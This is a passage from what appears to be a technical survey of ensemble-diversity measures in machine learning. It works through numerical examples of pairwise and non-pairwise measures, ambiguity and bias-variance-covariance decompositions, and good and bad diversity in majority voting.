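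When accuracy varies, the rankings can differ because p̄ also affects κ, θ and GD. In the breast cancer experiment with 14,700 ensembles, D̄, KW and E still ranked the ensembles identically, but θ had a rank correlation of −0.26 with D̄ and 0.93 with the mean joint failure rate. Using θ to compare ensembles of different accuracy may therefore mostly measure accuracy.

Kuncheva and Whitaker include Fleiss's kappa (κ) among the measures that are zero when members fail independently, but that is true only if the members have equal error rates. Suppose three members fail independently on 10%, 30% and 50% of items. Their mean disagreement is 0.447, while the denominator of κ is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, so κ is −0.06. This is almost the same value as in the 30-item example, where the failures are far from independent. The average of the pairwise error correlations is zero when members fail independently,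 even if their error rates differ.

### Why the vote fails in the 30-item example

The average error correlation of −0.065 conceals three very different pairs:

| Pair | Shared failures | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Models 1 and 2 | 8 | 0.44 |
| Models 1 and 3 | 2 | −0.39 |
| Models 2 and 3 | 3 | −0.25 |

If the models failed independently, each pair would share 4.8 failures on average. Models 1 and 2 share eight, and the majority vote is wrong on all eight even though model 3 is right. So an average near zero across pairs is not evidence that each pair is independent.

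The pairs share 13 failures in total, slightly fewer than the 14.4 expected under independence. The vote still does worse than it would with independent members, because the 13 shared failures are all on different items and each one makes the vote wrong. An item on which all three members fail counts as three shared failures, one for each pair, but makes the vote wrong only once. Independent members would all fail together on about two items in 30.

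Suppose we rearrange the failures so that all three members fail on four items and two fail on one other item. The pairs still share a total of 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 failures, and each member can still be 60% accurate. Every diversity measure in the earlier table stays the same except CFD, which rises from 0.717 to 0.833. Vote accuracy rises from 56.7% to 83.3%, because only five items now have two or more failures.

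In this comparison, CFD moves in the same direction as vote accuracy. It is also the only measure in that table by which the original example is less diverse than an independent ensemble. But the rearrangement raises the all-wrong rate from zero to 13.3%, so a higher CFD would mislead someone who wants at least one of the three models to be right.

### What the entropy measure and CFD add

Three members are either unanimous on an item or split two to one, and in a split, two of the three pairs disagree. E is therefore 1.5 times D̄. Replacing E with a true entropy would add no information, since every two-to-one split would still receive the same score.

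With more members, E is no longer tied to D̄. Here are two ensembles of five models tested on 12 items:

| | Ensemble X | Ensemble Y |
|---|---|---|
| Items with no failures | 0 | 4 |
| Items with one failure | 9 | 0 |
| Items with two failures | 0 | 3 |
| Items with three failures | 0 | 5 |
| Items with four failures | 3 | 0 |
| Average error rate | 35% | 35% |
| Mean disagreement | 0.40 | 0.40 |
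| E | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| CFD | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Vote accuracy | 75% | 58% |

KW, Fleiss's κ, θ and GD are the same for both ensembles because the average error rate and mean disagreement don't differ. E is higher for Y because Y's splits are closer to even, but CFD is higher for X because, on nine of X's 12 items, only one member fails. In this example, X also has the more accurate vote.

CFD depends on less information than its definition suggests. If a is the share of items that every member gets right, then

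CFD = (L/(L − 1)) × (1 − p̄/(1 − a)).

CFD adds only the all-right rate to the information in the average error rate, p̄. In a three-member ensemble, p̄, D̄ and CFD together determine how many items have zero, one, two and three failures, and so the accuracy of the vote, but they generally don't determine these in larger ensembles.

Partridge and Yates made a different criticism of CFD, that it ignores whether models that fail together give the same wrong answer. They added a measure called distinct-failure diversity, which is 0 if all models always fail with the same answer and 1 if every wrong answer is unique. This measure can be 1 even when every model fails on every item, so they combined it with CFD by taking the square root of their product. They tried the measures on neural networks trained to recognize the 26 letters of the alphabet. Nine networks selected for high CFD had a CFD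 of 0.81 on the test items and a distinct-failure diversity of 0.94.

### When right and wrong change places

Kuncheva and Whitaker give an extreme case in which the entropy measure E has no connection with accuracy. Two members are always right and a third is always wrong. The members split two to one on every item, so E is at its maximum of 1, and the majority vote is always right. If a copy of the third member replaces one of the first two, E is still 1, but the majority vote is always wrong.

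| | Two always right, one always wrong | One always right, two always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 1 |
| KW | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Fleiss's κ | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| θ | 0 | 0 |
| GD | 1 | 0.5 |
| CFD | 1 | 0.5 |
| Vote accuracy | 100% | 0% |

In both ensembles, E, KW, κ and θ indicate the greatest diversity possible with three members. Their values are the same in both because swapping successes and failures does not change them. Kuncheva and Whitaker's summary of the ten measures lists θ as lacking this symmetry, but θ is the variance of the share of members that succeed, which always equals the variance of the share that fail. GD and CFD differ between the ensembles because they depend only on cases where at least one member fails.

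This objection to the entropy measure is weaker than it may seem, because the members' average accuracy falls from 67% to 33% between the two ensembles, and that drop alone would lead one to expect a less accurate vote. Kuncheva and Whitaker argue that a diversity measure should not replace an estimate of accuracy. The 30-item example is more troubling because rearranging the failures changed the vote's accuracy by 27 percentage points while every member's accuracy stayed the same.

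### Pairwise independence and the all-wrong rate

Someone who relies on several models may care less about the majority vote than about the all-wrong rate, because choosing among the models' answers cannot produce the right one if every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that this rate cannot be calculated from pairwise measures for three or more models, even if every pair is exactly independent.

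Three models with error rates of 50% are enough for the proof. Let models 1 and 2 fail independently, so that the four combinations of their results are equally likely. Model 3 can then follow either of two rules:

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 under rule A | Model 3 under rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
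| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

Model 3 fails under rule A when exactly one of the other two models fails, and under rule B when both or neither fail. Under either rule, model 3 fails half the time, and knowing the result of one other model doesn't help predict whether it will fail. If model 1 is right, model 3 is right for one of model 2's two possible results and wrong for the other. Every pair therefore has a joint failure rate of 1/4, the product of the two models' error rates. The same is true if model 3 fails at random, independently of the other two.

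| How model 3 fails | All-wrong rate | Vote accuracy | CFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| Independently | 1/8 | 50% | 0.64 |
| Rule B | 1/4 | 75% | 0.75 |

Every pair has the same two-by-two table in all three cases, so no pairwise statistic can distinguish all-wrong rates of 0, 1/8 and 1/4. The rates 0 and 1/4 are the extremes, since the all-wrong rate cannot be negative or exceed the joint failure rate of any pair. Choosing randomly between rule A and rule B for each item can produce any rate in between.

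CFD differs between the three cases, but it is highest where the all-wrong rate is highest. Under rule B, at least one model fails on each item. On three-quarters of the items only one model fails, and CFD gives each of these items the same weight as an item on which all three fail.

The same uncertainty exists at more realistic error rates. Suppose three models each fail on 10% of items, and each pair fails together on exactly 1%, as independence requires. If the three models were mutually independent, they would all fail together on 0.1% of items. With only pairwise independence, that rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1%, so multiplying the three error rates could underestimate it by up to a factor of ten.

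Chen describes this as a classical fact of probability and notes that adding more independent models extends the proof to pools of any size. In practice, one learns the all-wrong rate by counting the items on which every model fails. Chen did this for 67 language models and found that they all missed the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems.

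## Splitting the error of averaged predictions into accuracy and diversity

The measures described so far all use correctness records, and on their own they are weak guides to how accurate a majority vote will be. The relationship between diversity and accuracy is much clearer for models that predict numbers. If an ensemble averages its members' predictions, its squared error (the square of the difference between its prediction and the correct value) is exactly the members' average squared error minus a term for how much they disagree. Krogh and Vedelsby derived this formula in 1994 in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*.

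### Ambiguity

Suppose the correct value is 10 and three members predict 8, 11 and 14:

| | Prediction | Squared loss | Squared distance from the average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| Member 2 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Member 3 | 14 | 16 | 9 |
| **Average** | **11** | **7** | **6** |

The ensemble predicts 11, so its loss is 1. This equals the members' average loss (7) minus the average squared distance between their predictions and the ensemble's (6), which Krogh and Vedelsby named the ambiguity.

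To see why this always works, let y be the correct value, f_i the prediction of member i, and f̄ the average prediction. Each member's error has two parts:

f_i − y = (f_i − f̄) + (f̄ − y).

Squaring the right-hand side gives (f_i − f̄)² + (f̄ − y)² + 2(f_i − f̄)(f̄ − y). The last term disappears when you average over the members, because the distances above and below f̄ cancel. Rearranging what remains gives

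(f̄ − y)² = average of (f_i − y)² − average of (f_i − f̄)²,

or ensemble loss = average loss − ambiguity. Krogh and Vedelsby also allow weighted averages, as long as no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1.

Ambiguity is the amount by which the ensemble's squared loss falls below the average squared loss of its members. It is never negative, so the ensemble's loss cannot exceed that average. The ensemble can still do worse than its best member, and in the example member 2 alone does as well as the ensemble. The guarantee depends on averaging the predictions. If the ensemble instead used its members' highest prediction, 14, its loss would be 16.

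Researchers can calculate ambiguity from unlabeled data because its formula doesn't include the correct value. Krogh and Vedelsby used it to choose training examples for five neural networks that were learning a simple function. At each step they took 800 random inputs and added the one with the highest ambiguity to the training set, along with its correct value. The resulting ensemble was more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen examples. Ambiguity is useful here because the average loss on an input is always at least as large as the ambiguity on that input. But low ambiguity doesn't imply low loss. If the correct value in the example were 20, the ambiguity would still be 6, while the ensemble's loss would be 81.

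The Kohavi-Wolpert variance from the previous section is the ambiguity of the members' correctness records, where 1 means correct and 0 means wrong. If k of L members fail on an item, their records average 1 − k/L against a target of 1. The average loss is k/L, the ambiguity is (k/L)(1 − k/L), and the squared loss of the average is (k/L)². In the 30-item example, (k/L)² averages 0.400 − 0.170 = 0.230 over all items. It stays at 0.230 after the rearrangement that raised the vote's accuracy from 56.7% to 83.3%. The formula is exact in both cases, but it gives the squared share of wrong votes, while a majority vote depends only on whether that share is above one half.

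### Bias, variance and covariance

Ambiguity describes one particular set of trained models. Retraining them with different data or different random starting weights would change their predictions. Brown and colleagues illustrate this with a network that learns the sine function from a random sample of points. The correct value of sin(2) is about 0.909, and different training runs produce estimates scattered around some average.

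Write E[f] for a model's average prediction on a given input over all possible training runs. The model's bias is E[f] − y, and its variance is the average of (f − E[f])². The proof above works here too, with training runs in place of members:

expected loss = bias² + variance.

This formula assumes that the correct value is exact. If the labels contain random noise, the error includes an extra noise term that no model can remove.

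A large ensemble of sine networks will settle near the average estimate that such networks produce. If that average is 0.95 instead of the correct value, 0.909, adding more networks will not remove the error.

An ensemble's average prediction has a bias and a variance of its own. Its bias is the average of its members' biases. Its variance includes the covariance of each pair of members, which is the average of (f_i − E[f_i])(f_j − E[f_j]) over training runs. The covariance is positive if the two predictions tend to be unusually high in the same runs. To find the variance of an average of L predictions, add up L variances and L(L − 1) covariances and divide by L². This gives

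expected ensemble loss = (average bias)² + (1/L) × average variance + (1 − 1/L) × average covariance.

*Generalization error of ensemble estimators* (Ueda and Nakano, 1996) introduced this decomposition to machine learning. *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles* (Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo, 2005) points out that Markowitz had published an equivalent formula in 1952, in work that became a foundation of financial portfolio theory.

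Suppose five members each have a bias of 2 and a variance of 4, and each pair has a covariance of 1. One member alone has an expected loss of 4 + 4 = 8, while the ensemble's expected loss is 4 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 5.6. Adding more such members can bring the loss close to 5, the squared bias plus the covariance, but no lower. A negative covariance would reduce the loss further. However, the average covariance of L members cannot be below −(average variance)/(L − 1), because the ensemble's variance would then be negative.

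The two decompositions fit together as follows:

- expected average loss = (average bias)² + average variance + spread
- expected ambiguity = average variance + spread − variance of the ensemble

The spread is the average squared distance between each member's long-run prediction, E[f_i], and the ensemble's. It is zero in the example because all five members have the same bias. The members' average variance is 4 and the ensemble's variance is 1.6, so the expected ambiguity is 4 − 1.6 = 2.4. Subtracting this from the members' average loss of 8 again gives the ensemble's loss of 5.6.

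The average variance and the spread appear in both lines. Increasing the spread raises the ambiguity and the average loss by the same amount, so the ensemble's loss doesn't change. Increasing the average variance raises the average loss by more than the ambiguity, because it also adds to the variance of the ensemble. If the five members' variance rose from 4 to 5 and their covariance stayed at 1, the average loss would rise by 1 and the ambiguity by only 0.8. Lowering the covariance raises the ambiguity without raising the average loss. (The survey by Brown and colleagues leaves out the spread, so its version is correct only when all members have the same long-run prediction.)

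### Classifiers that estimate probabilities

Many classifiers estimate the probability of each class and then choose the most likely one, so an ensemble can average these estimates before choosing. In *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification*, Tumer and Ghosh worked out how much this reduces the error rate.

When each input is a single number and belongs to one of two classes, the best classifier switches from one class to the other at the point where both are equally likely. It still makes mistakes because both classes occur on each side of that point, and the rate of these unavoidable mistakes is the Bayes error. A real classifier's probability estimates contain noise, so it switches at some distance b from the best point and chooses the less likely class for inputs in between. Near the best point, the gap between the two true probabilities grows with distance at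 a constant rate s. The added error is therefore the area of a triangle with base b and height sb, or sb²/2. If the noise averages zero, the expected added error is proportional to the variance of b.

Averaging the estimates of L classifiers reduces that variance. If δ is the average correlation between the noise in different classifiers' estimates,

added error of the ensemble = added error of one member × (1 + δ(L − 1))/L.

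The fraction follows from the variance and covariance terms in Ueda and Nakano's formula. If every member has variance v and every pair has covariance δv, those terms sum to v/L + (1 − 1/L)δv = v(1 + δ(L − 1))/L.

Suppose each member has an error rate of 10%, made up of 6% Bayes error and 4% added error. With ten members and δ = 0, the added error falls to 0.4% and the total to 6.4%. If δ is 0.5 instead, the added error falls only to 2.2%, for a total of 8.2%, and no number of members can bring the added error below 2%.

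The formula requires several assumptions:

- The noise averages zero for every classifier and has the same variance in each.
- The noise in a classifier's estimate for one class is independent of the noise in its estimate for the other.
- The switching points are close enough to the best point for the true probability curves to be nearly straight.

Tumer and Ghosh also considered biased classifiers, whose switching points are off in one direction on average. If all of them are off by the same amount, averaging does not reduce the error due to bias. They suggest keeping bias low from the start, for example by using a larger network than the task requires.

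δ describes correlation between the noise in the classifiers' probability estimates, and is easily confused with the error correlation ρ, which describes their failures. Two classifiers with perfect probability estimates have no noise to correlate, yet they make exactly the same mistakes, which are those in the Bayes error. In the example, they would fail together on 6% of items, compared with 0.36% if their failures were independent.

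### Other losses and the combiners they require

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extended the ambiguity formula from squared loss to a wide range of other losses:

expected ensemble loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity.

Diversity here is the expected ambiguity. The formula comes from averaging the identity ensemble loss = average loss − ambiguity over training runs, and then splitting each member's expected loss into noise, bias and variance. For squared loss, the average bias in this formula is the average of the members' squared biases, whereas Ueda and Nakano average the biases before squaring.

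The formula holds for a family of losses known as Bregman divergences. Each is defined by a bowl-shaped curve, and the loss is the height of the curve at the correct value above the tangent drawn at the prediction. The curve q², for example, produces squared loss. Cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gave to the correct class, also belongs to the family. The bias-variance formula for the whole family comes from Pfau's 2013 manuscript, *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (2025). Wood and colleagues left open exactly which losses split in this way. *Bias-variance decompositions* (2025) calls the split "the exclusive privilege of Bregman divergences" in its subtitle, though the paper uses a broadened version of the family. The 0/1 loss is outside the family, and Wood and colleagues prove that the effect of diversity on this loss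 always depends on the correct label.

Each loss requires its own method of combining predictions. The ensemble's output must be the value that would give the members the lowest average loss if it were the correct answer:

| Loss | Required combiner |
|---|---|
| Squared loss | Arithmetic mean |
| Cross-entropy | Normalized geometric mean |
| Poisson loss, for counts | Geometric mean |
| Itakura-Saito loss, for ratios between positive numbers | Harmonic mean |

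The normalized geometric mean is the Lth root of the product of the L members' probabilities for each class, rescaled so that the results sum to 1. Wood and colleagues give an example in which two members predict probabilities of 0.7 and 0.97 for a class. The geometric means are √(0.7 × 0.97) = 0.824 for that class and √(0.3 × 0.03) = 0.095 for its alternative, so the rescaled probability of the class is 0.824/(0.824 + 0.095) = 0.897. Averaging the logarithms of the members' odds and converting the result back into a probability gives the same answer.

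The arithmetic mean of the two predictions is 0.835. This is how much each method lowers cross-entropy compared with the members' average:

| Combiner | Combined probability | Gain if the class is correct | Gain if the alternative is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized geometric mean | 0.897 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.835 | 0.013 | 0.553 |

The gain from the normalized geometric mean is the same whichever class is correct, so it can be calculated without labels. The gain from the arithmetic mean depends on which class is correct, but Wood and colleagues prove that it is never negative. They don't claim that the normalized geometric mean makes a better ensemble.

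Audhkhasi, Sethy and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity*, instead kept the arithmetic mean for every loss and accepted an approximate decomposition. Their formula covers any loss whose slope changes smoothly. It is exact for squared loss, but for other losses it can be inaccurate on inputs where several members' predictions are far from the correct value.

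### More diversity does not always mean less error

Wood and colleagues estimated bias, variance and diversity for ensembles built by bagging, which trains each member on a random resample of the training data. Estimating these terms requires training the whole ensemble many times, so for their neural networks they ran 100 trials, each with a random 90% of the data.

One experiment used decision trees to predict house prices in California. Each tree could ask at most eight questions in a row. As the researchers added trees, the average bias and average variance stayed constant while diversity grew, so the whole improvement came from diversity. They also compared several ensembles of 30 trees with a single tree:

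| Model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single tree, at most eight questions | 0.47 |
| Bagged trees, at most eight questions | 0.35 |
| Bagged trees, no limit | 0.30 |
| Random forest | 0.28 |

A random forest is a bagged ensemble whose trees consider only a random selection of features at each split. Its trees had the highest average variance, but their greater diversity more than offset this. In large ensembles, diversity canceled nearly all of the variance, and almost all the remaining error was bias. For the bagged trees with no limit, the average bias was about 0.28. Adding trees could not reduce this bias, because diversity cannot exceed the average variance when all members come from the same training procedure.

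Another experiment used networks that recognize handwritten digits. Ensembles of networks with 20 hidden units were more diverse than ensembles of networks with 100. But the larger networks had lower average bias and variance, and their ensembles were more accurate.

These results explain why diversity can seem to predict improvement well in one experiment and poorly in another. When only the number of digit-recognizing networks changed, the squared correlation between diversity and the reduction in classification errors was above 0.99 for both network sizes. When Wood and colleagues fixed the number of bagged trees at ten and changed their depth, the squared correlation was about 0.59. Deeper trees have different biases and variances, so diversity was not the only term that changed. A larger diversity term means lower expected loss only if average bias and average variance stay the same.

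The three predictions from the start of this section show how badly the inference can fail otherwise. The correct value is still 10:

| Predictions | Average loss | Ambiguity | Ensemble loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 11, 14 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 1 |
| 1, 11, 21 | 67.7 | 66.7 | 1 |
| 4, 11, 21 | 52.7 | 48.7 | 4 |

Ambiguity is 11 times as high in the second row as in the first, but it only offsets the members' larger errors. Ambiguity is eight times as high in the third row as in the first, and the ensemble's loss is four times as high.

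Less accurate members can still be worth accepting if they add diversity. In *Learning with ensembles*, Sollich and Krogh solved a simple model of ensembles of linear predictors exactly. They found that large ensembles benefit from members that overfit, or follow the quirks of their own training data too closely, because averaging removes much of the variance that overfitting causes. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo studied how to control the balance between accuracy and diversity directly, by training members to minimize their average loss minus a chosen multiple of the ambiguity. Setting the multiple to 0 trains each member separately, and setting it to 1 trains the whole ensemble as a single model.

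### Zero covariance and shared bias

If two models come from separate training runs, with independently drawn data and starting weights, the covariance of their predictions is zero. This does not show that they fail independently, because the covariance measures only how their predictions vary together across training runs on a fixed input. It leaves out bias, and both models can be biased on the same inputs.

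Suppose two models estimate some quantity, and an estimate counts as a failure if it is off by more than 5. On 90% of inputs, neither model is biased. On the other 10%, both overestimate by 8 on average, perhaps because they learned from sources that contain the same mistake. Training also adds a random error to each estimate, which is +6 with probability 5%, −6 with probability 5%, and otherwise zero. These random errors are independent across models and inputs.

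| Inputs | Share of inputs | Bias of both models | Covariance | Each model's error rate | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0 | 0 | 10% | 1% |
| Misleading | 10% | +8 | 0 | 95% | 90.25% |
| **All** | **100%** | | | **18.5%** | **9.9%** |

If the failures were marginally independent, the joint failure rate would be 0.185 × 0.185 = 3.4%. The actual rate is nearly three times as high, and the error correlation is 0.43.

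Averaging the two models barely helps on the misleading inputs. Each random error has a variance of 3.6, so the expected loss there is 64 + 3.6 = 67.6 for a single model and 64 + 1.8 = 65.8 for the average of two. With 100 such models, the expected loss would still be just over 64.

Comparing the two estimates also would not reveal which inputs are misleading. The shared bias moves both estimates by the same amount, so the expected ambiguity is 1.8 on both kinds of input. Krogh and Vedelsby made a similar observation about strongly biased ensembles, whose networks learn very similar functions and agree even on inputs outside the training set. You need the correct values to detect the shared bias in this example.

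An engineer who has the correct values could calculate the covariance of the two models' errors across test items. In the example, this covariance is 5.76, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.62, because both models make large errors on the misleading inputs. The engineer needs only one trained copy of each model for this calculation, whereas the covariance in Ueda and Nakano's formula is a different quantity that describes how predictions on a fixed input vary when the models are retrained.

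Averaging can help even when models' failures are dependent. Suppose that on the misleading inputs model 1 still overestimates by 8 on average, but model 2 underestimates by 8. The error rates, joint failure rates and error correlation of 0.43 in the original example all stay the same. But the biases now cancel, and the expected loss of the averaged estimate on those inputs falls from 65.8 to 1.8. This is possible because the members' long-run predictions differ, and Wood and colleagues call the spread between them disparity. Disparity is zero for models from the same training procedure. Combining different kinds of models can create disparity and so reduce bias, but two models that both overestimate by 8 on average have none, however differently they were built. Correctness records can't distinguish that pair from the pair with opposite biases, because they don't show the direction of an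 error.

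## Why diversity can help or hurt a majority vote

When an ensemble averages its members' numerical predictions, disagreement among them always makes its squared loss lower than their average squared loss. A majority vote has no such guarantee under the 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The same disagreement can make the vote better or worse than its average member, depending on which label is correct.

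Suppose three classifiers estimate the probability of class A at 80%, 60% and 40%, and the only alternative is class B. The average estimate is 60%. If each classifier instead votes for the class it rates as more likely, A wins by two votes to one.

| Correct class | Members' average squared loss | Squared loss of the average | Reduction | Members' average 0/1 loss | 0/1 loss of the vote | Reduction |
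|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.187 | 0.160 | 0.027 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.387 | 0.360 | 0.027 | 0.67 | 1 | −0.33 |

Averaging reduces the squared loss by the same amount whichever class is correct. The vote reduces the 0/1 loss by 1/3 if A is correct, because it discards the minority's wrong answer, but increases it by 1/3 if B is correct, because it discards the only right answer.

### What decompositions of the 0/1 loss give up

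Researchers met the same obstacle when they tried to split a single classifier's 0/1 loss into bias and variance. Domingos's *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition* defines the main prediction as the label that a learning method predicts most often across training runs. Bias is the loss of the main prediction, and variance is the share of training runs that predict a different label.

Suppose 60% of training runs predict class 1 and 40% predict class 0. The main prediction is then class 1, and the variance is 0.4. If class 1 is correct, the bias is 0 and the expected loss is 0 + 0.4 = 0.4. If class 0 is correct, the bias is 1 and the expected loss is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Variance therefore adds to the loss where the main prediction is right and subtracts from it where the main prediction is wrong. With more than two classes, it subtracts less, because some runs that differ from a wrong main prediction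 are also wrong.

Domingos defines variance so that it doesn't depend on the correct label, but his bias and variance don't simply add up to the loss. Kong and Dietterich had kept the simple sum in 1995 by defining variance as the loss minus bias. Their variance can be negative, which Kohavi and Wolpert objected to. James and Hastie kept the sum by distinguishing variance from its effect on the loss. That effect can be negative and depends on the correct label.

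### Good and bad diversity

The same reasoning applies to an ensemble if its members replace the training runs and the majority vote replaces the main prediction. Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *“Good” and “Bad” Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, derived the resulting formula for two-class tasks when the ensemble has an odd number of members.

Write the two labels as +1 and −1. Let y be the correct label, h_i the label that member i chooses and H the label that wins the vote. The product y × h_i is +1 if the member is right and −1 if it is wrong, so the 0/1 losses are

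member's loss = (1 − y h_i)/2 and vote's loss = (1 − yH)/2.

In the same way, (1 − h_i H)/2 is 1 if member i voted against the majority and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the members' average loss from the vote's loss gives

vote's loss − average loss = average of (y h_i − yH)/2.

H² is always 1, so y h_i can also be written as yH × h_i H. Taking out the common factor yH turns the right-hand side into

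−yH × average of (1 − h_i H)/2,

which is −yH times the share of members that the majority outvoted. The factor yH is +1 when the vote is right and −1 when it is wrong. Averaging over all items therefore gives

vote error = average member error − good diversity + bad diversity.

Good diversity is the share of members outvoted on items where the vote is right, and bad diversity is the same share on items where the vote is wrong. Each is averaged over the whole test set, with items outside its category counted as zero. The vote's accuracy minus the average member's accuracy equals good diversity minus bad diversity.

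When three members of a five-member ensemble outvote the other two, the fraction that disagrees with the vote is 0.4. If the majority is right, the average loss is 0.4 and the vote's loss is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. If the majority is wrong, the average loss is 0.6 and the vote's loss is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.

Wood and colleagues note that Didaci and co-authors extended the idea to more than two classes in 2013. The formula still holds if bad diversity counts only the members that are right when the vote is wrong. A member can also disagree with a wrong vote and still be wrong, but that disagreement does not affect the gain.

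### Wasted votes

Brown and Kuncheva also explain the two terms by counting wasted votes. If all five members of an ensemble are right, two votes are surplus, because three would have been enough. Disagreement reduces this surplus when the majority is right, but when the majority is wrong, every correct vote is wasted. For a given number of correct votes across all items, an ensemble is most accurate when its correct majorities are as narrow as possible and its wrong decisions are unanimous.

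This explains why rearranging the members' failures made the vote much more accurate in the 30-item example from the section on measures for three or more models.

| | Items where the vote wins 2–1 | Items where the vote loses 2–1 | Good diversity | Bad diversity | Vote error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 13 | 0.111 | 0.144 | 43.3% |
| Rearranged | 22 | 1 | 0.244 | 0.011 | 16.7% |

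Good and bad diversity add up to 0.256 in both rows. The rearrangement only moved disagreement from items that the vote loses to items that it wins. The entropy measure E cannot register this, because for an odd number of members L in a two-class task,

good diversity + bad diversity = E × (L − 1)/(2L).

E thus adds together two quantities that have opposite effects on the vote.

### The patterns of success and failure

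*Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion* (Kuncheva, Whitaker, Shipp and colleagues, 2003) names the best and worst ways to distribute correct votes among equally accurate members. In the pattern of success, the correct answer wins by one vote on as many items as possible, and every member is wrong on the rest. In the pattern of failure, the correct answer falls one vote short of a majority on as many items as possible, and every member is right on the rest.

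With three members that are each 60% accurate, the pattern of success has each pair right on a separate share α of the items while the third member is wrong. Each member belongs to two pairs, so 2α = 0.6 and α = 0.3. The vote is right on 3 × 0.3 = 90% of items, and all three members fail on the other 10%. One member in three is outvoted on each item the vote gets right, so good diversity is 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. Bad diversity is zero because the members all agree when the vote is wrong. Subtracting good diversity from the average member error gives a vote error of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1.

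In the pattern of failure, each member is the only one to be right on a share β of the items, and all three are right on the remaining 1 − 3β. Each member's accuracy is 1 − 2β = 0.6, so β = 0.2. The vote is right only on the 40% of items where all three members are right. Good diversity is zero and bad diversity is 0.2, which adds to each member's error of 0.4 to give a vote error of 0.6.

Here are the two patterns next to independent members and two other arrangements, all with 60% accurate members:

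| Arrangement | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Good diversity | Bad diversity | Vote accuracy | Q of every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of success | 0% | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.300 | 0 | 90% | −0.5 |
| Independent | 21.6% | 43.2% | 28.8% | 6.4% | 0.144 | 0.096 | 64.8% | 0 |
| Pattern of failure | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0 | 0.200 | 40% | +0.33 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 0.100 | 0.100 | 60% | +0.33 |
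| Mostly narrow wins | 20% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 0.200 | 0 | 80% | +0.33 |

In the first three rows, negative dependence, as measured by Yule's Q, seems to help the vote, and positive dependence seems to hurt it. But no pairwise statistic, including Q, distinguishes the last three rows, which are ensembles A, B and C from the first section. The sum of good and bad diversity doesn't distinguish them either, because it is 0.2 for all three.

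The pattern of failure is better than the pattern of success when only one member needs to be right, because its three members never all fail on the same item. In the pattern of success, all three fail together on 10% of items, which is more often than independent members would.

In their earlier paper on independence, Kuncheva and colleagues checked how often dependence helps by listing all 36,151 combinations in which three members each get 60 of 100 items right. The majority vote was more accurate than the 64.8% expected from independent members in 41.3% of the combinations, and less accurate than the members' 60% in 31.2%. The average Q was −0.11 in the combinations where the vote exceeded 64.8% and +0.23 in the rest, but Q varied widely within both groups. These percentages weight every combination equally, and nobody knows which combinations are likely among real classifiers.

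They also looked for a value of Q low enough to guarantee a more accurate vote than independent members would produce. With 30 test items and members that were 60% accurate, an average Q of about −0.43 was enough, but with members that were 90% accurate, the average had to be −1.

### How far the vote can be from its members

The general limits follow from counting votes in a two-class task. Suppose L members have an average error rate of e, where L is odd. They cast L(1 − e) correct votes per item on average, and the vote needs (L + 1)/2 of them to win an item. It therefore cannot win more than a share 2L(1 − e)/(L + 1) of the items. Each item that it loses takes at least (L + 1)/2 wrong votes, and the members cast Le of those per item. This gives

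lowest possible vote error = max(0, 1 − 2L(1 − e)/(L + 1))

highest possible vote error = min(1, 2Le/(L + 1)).

Brown and Kuncheva obtain the same expressions, apart from the cap at 1, by putting the two patterns into their formula. (They call the second one a lower bound on the error, but it is the error in the pattern of failure, which is the worst case.)

| Average member error | 3 members | 9 members | Limit for very large ensembles |
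|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0–15% | 0–18% | 0–20% |
| 30% | 0–45% | 0–54% | 0–60% |
| 40% | 10–60% | 0–72% | 0–80% |
| 60% | 40–90% | 28–100% | 20–100% |

Adding members widens the range of a majority vote's possible accuracy in both directions. If each member is right 60% of the time, the vote's error rate approaches zero as independent members are added, but it could approach 80% if the members are dependent. A vote's error rate is always less than twice its members' average, so bad diversity can do less harm when members rarely fail.

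The best outcomes in this range are hard to achieve. In *A theoretical analysis of the limits of majority voting errors for multiple classifier systems*, Ruta and Gabrys (2002) consider negatively correlated classifiers very unlikely in real classification problems and their benefits usually unattainable.

### Good and bad diversity in simulated ensembles

Brown and Kuncheva measured both terms in a simulation. Each classifier tried to tell apart the two colors of a tilted checkerboard using a random straight line that assigned one color to each side. They made one pool of 2,000 such lines, which were only slightly better than chance, and another from the best 2,000 of 8,000 lines. From each pool they drew 50 ensembles at each of 13 sizes, from one member to 1,001.

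Ensembles from the random pool improved more over their individual members, but ensembles from the selected pool had lower vote error. Both good and bad diversity reached higher values in the random pool. Less accurate members allow more narrow wins, in which the vote is right even though many members are wrong.

Ensembles of three varied widely. Some were much more accurate than their average member, close to the pattern of success, while others from the random pool were much less accurate. With 1,001 members, the 50 ensembles from each pool differed little from one another in their amounts of good and bad diversity. A favorable balance in one small ensemble may therefore be mostly luck.

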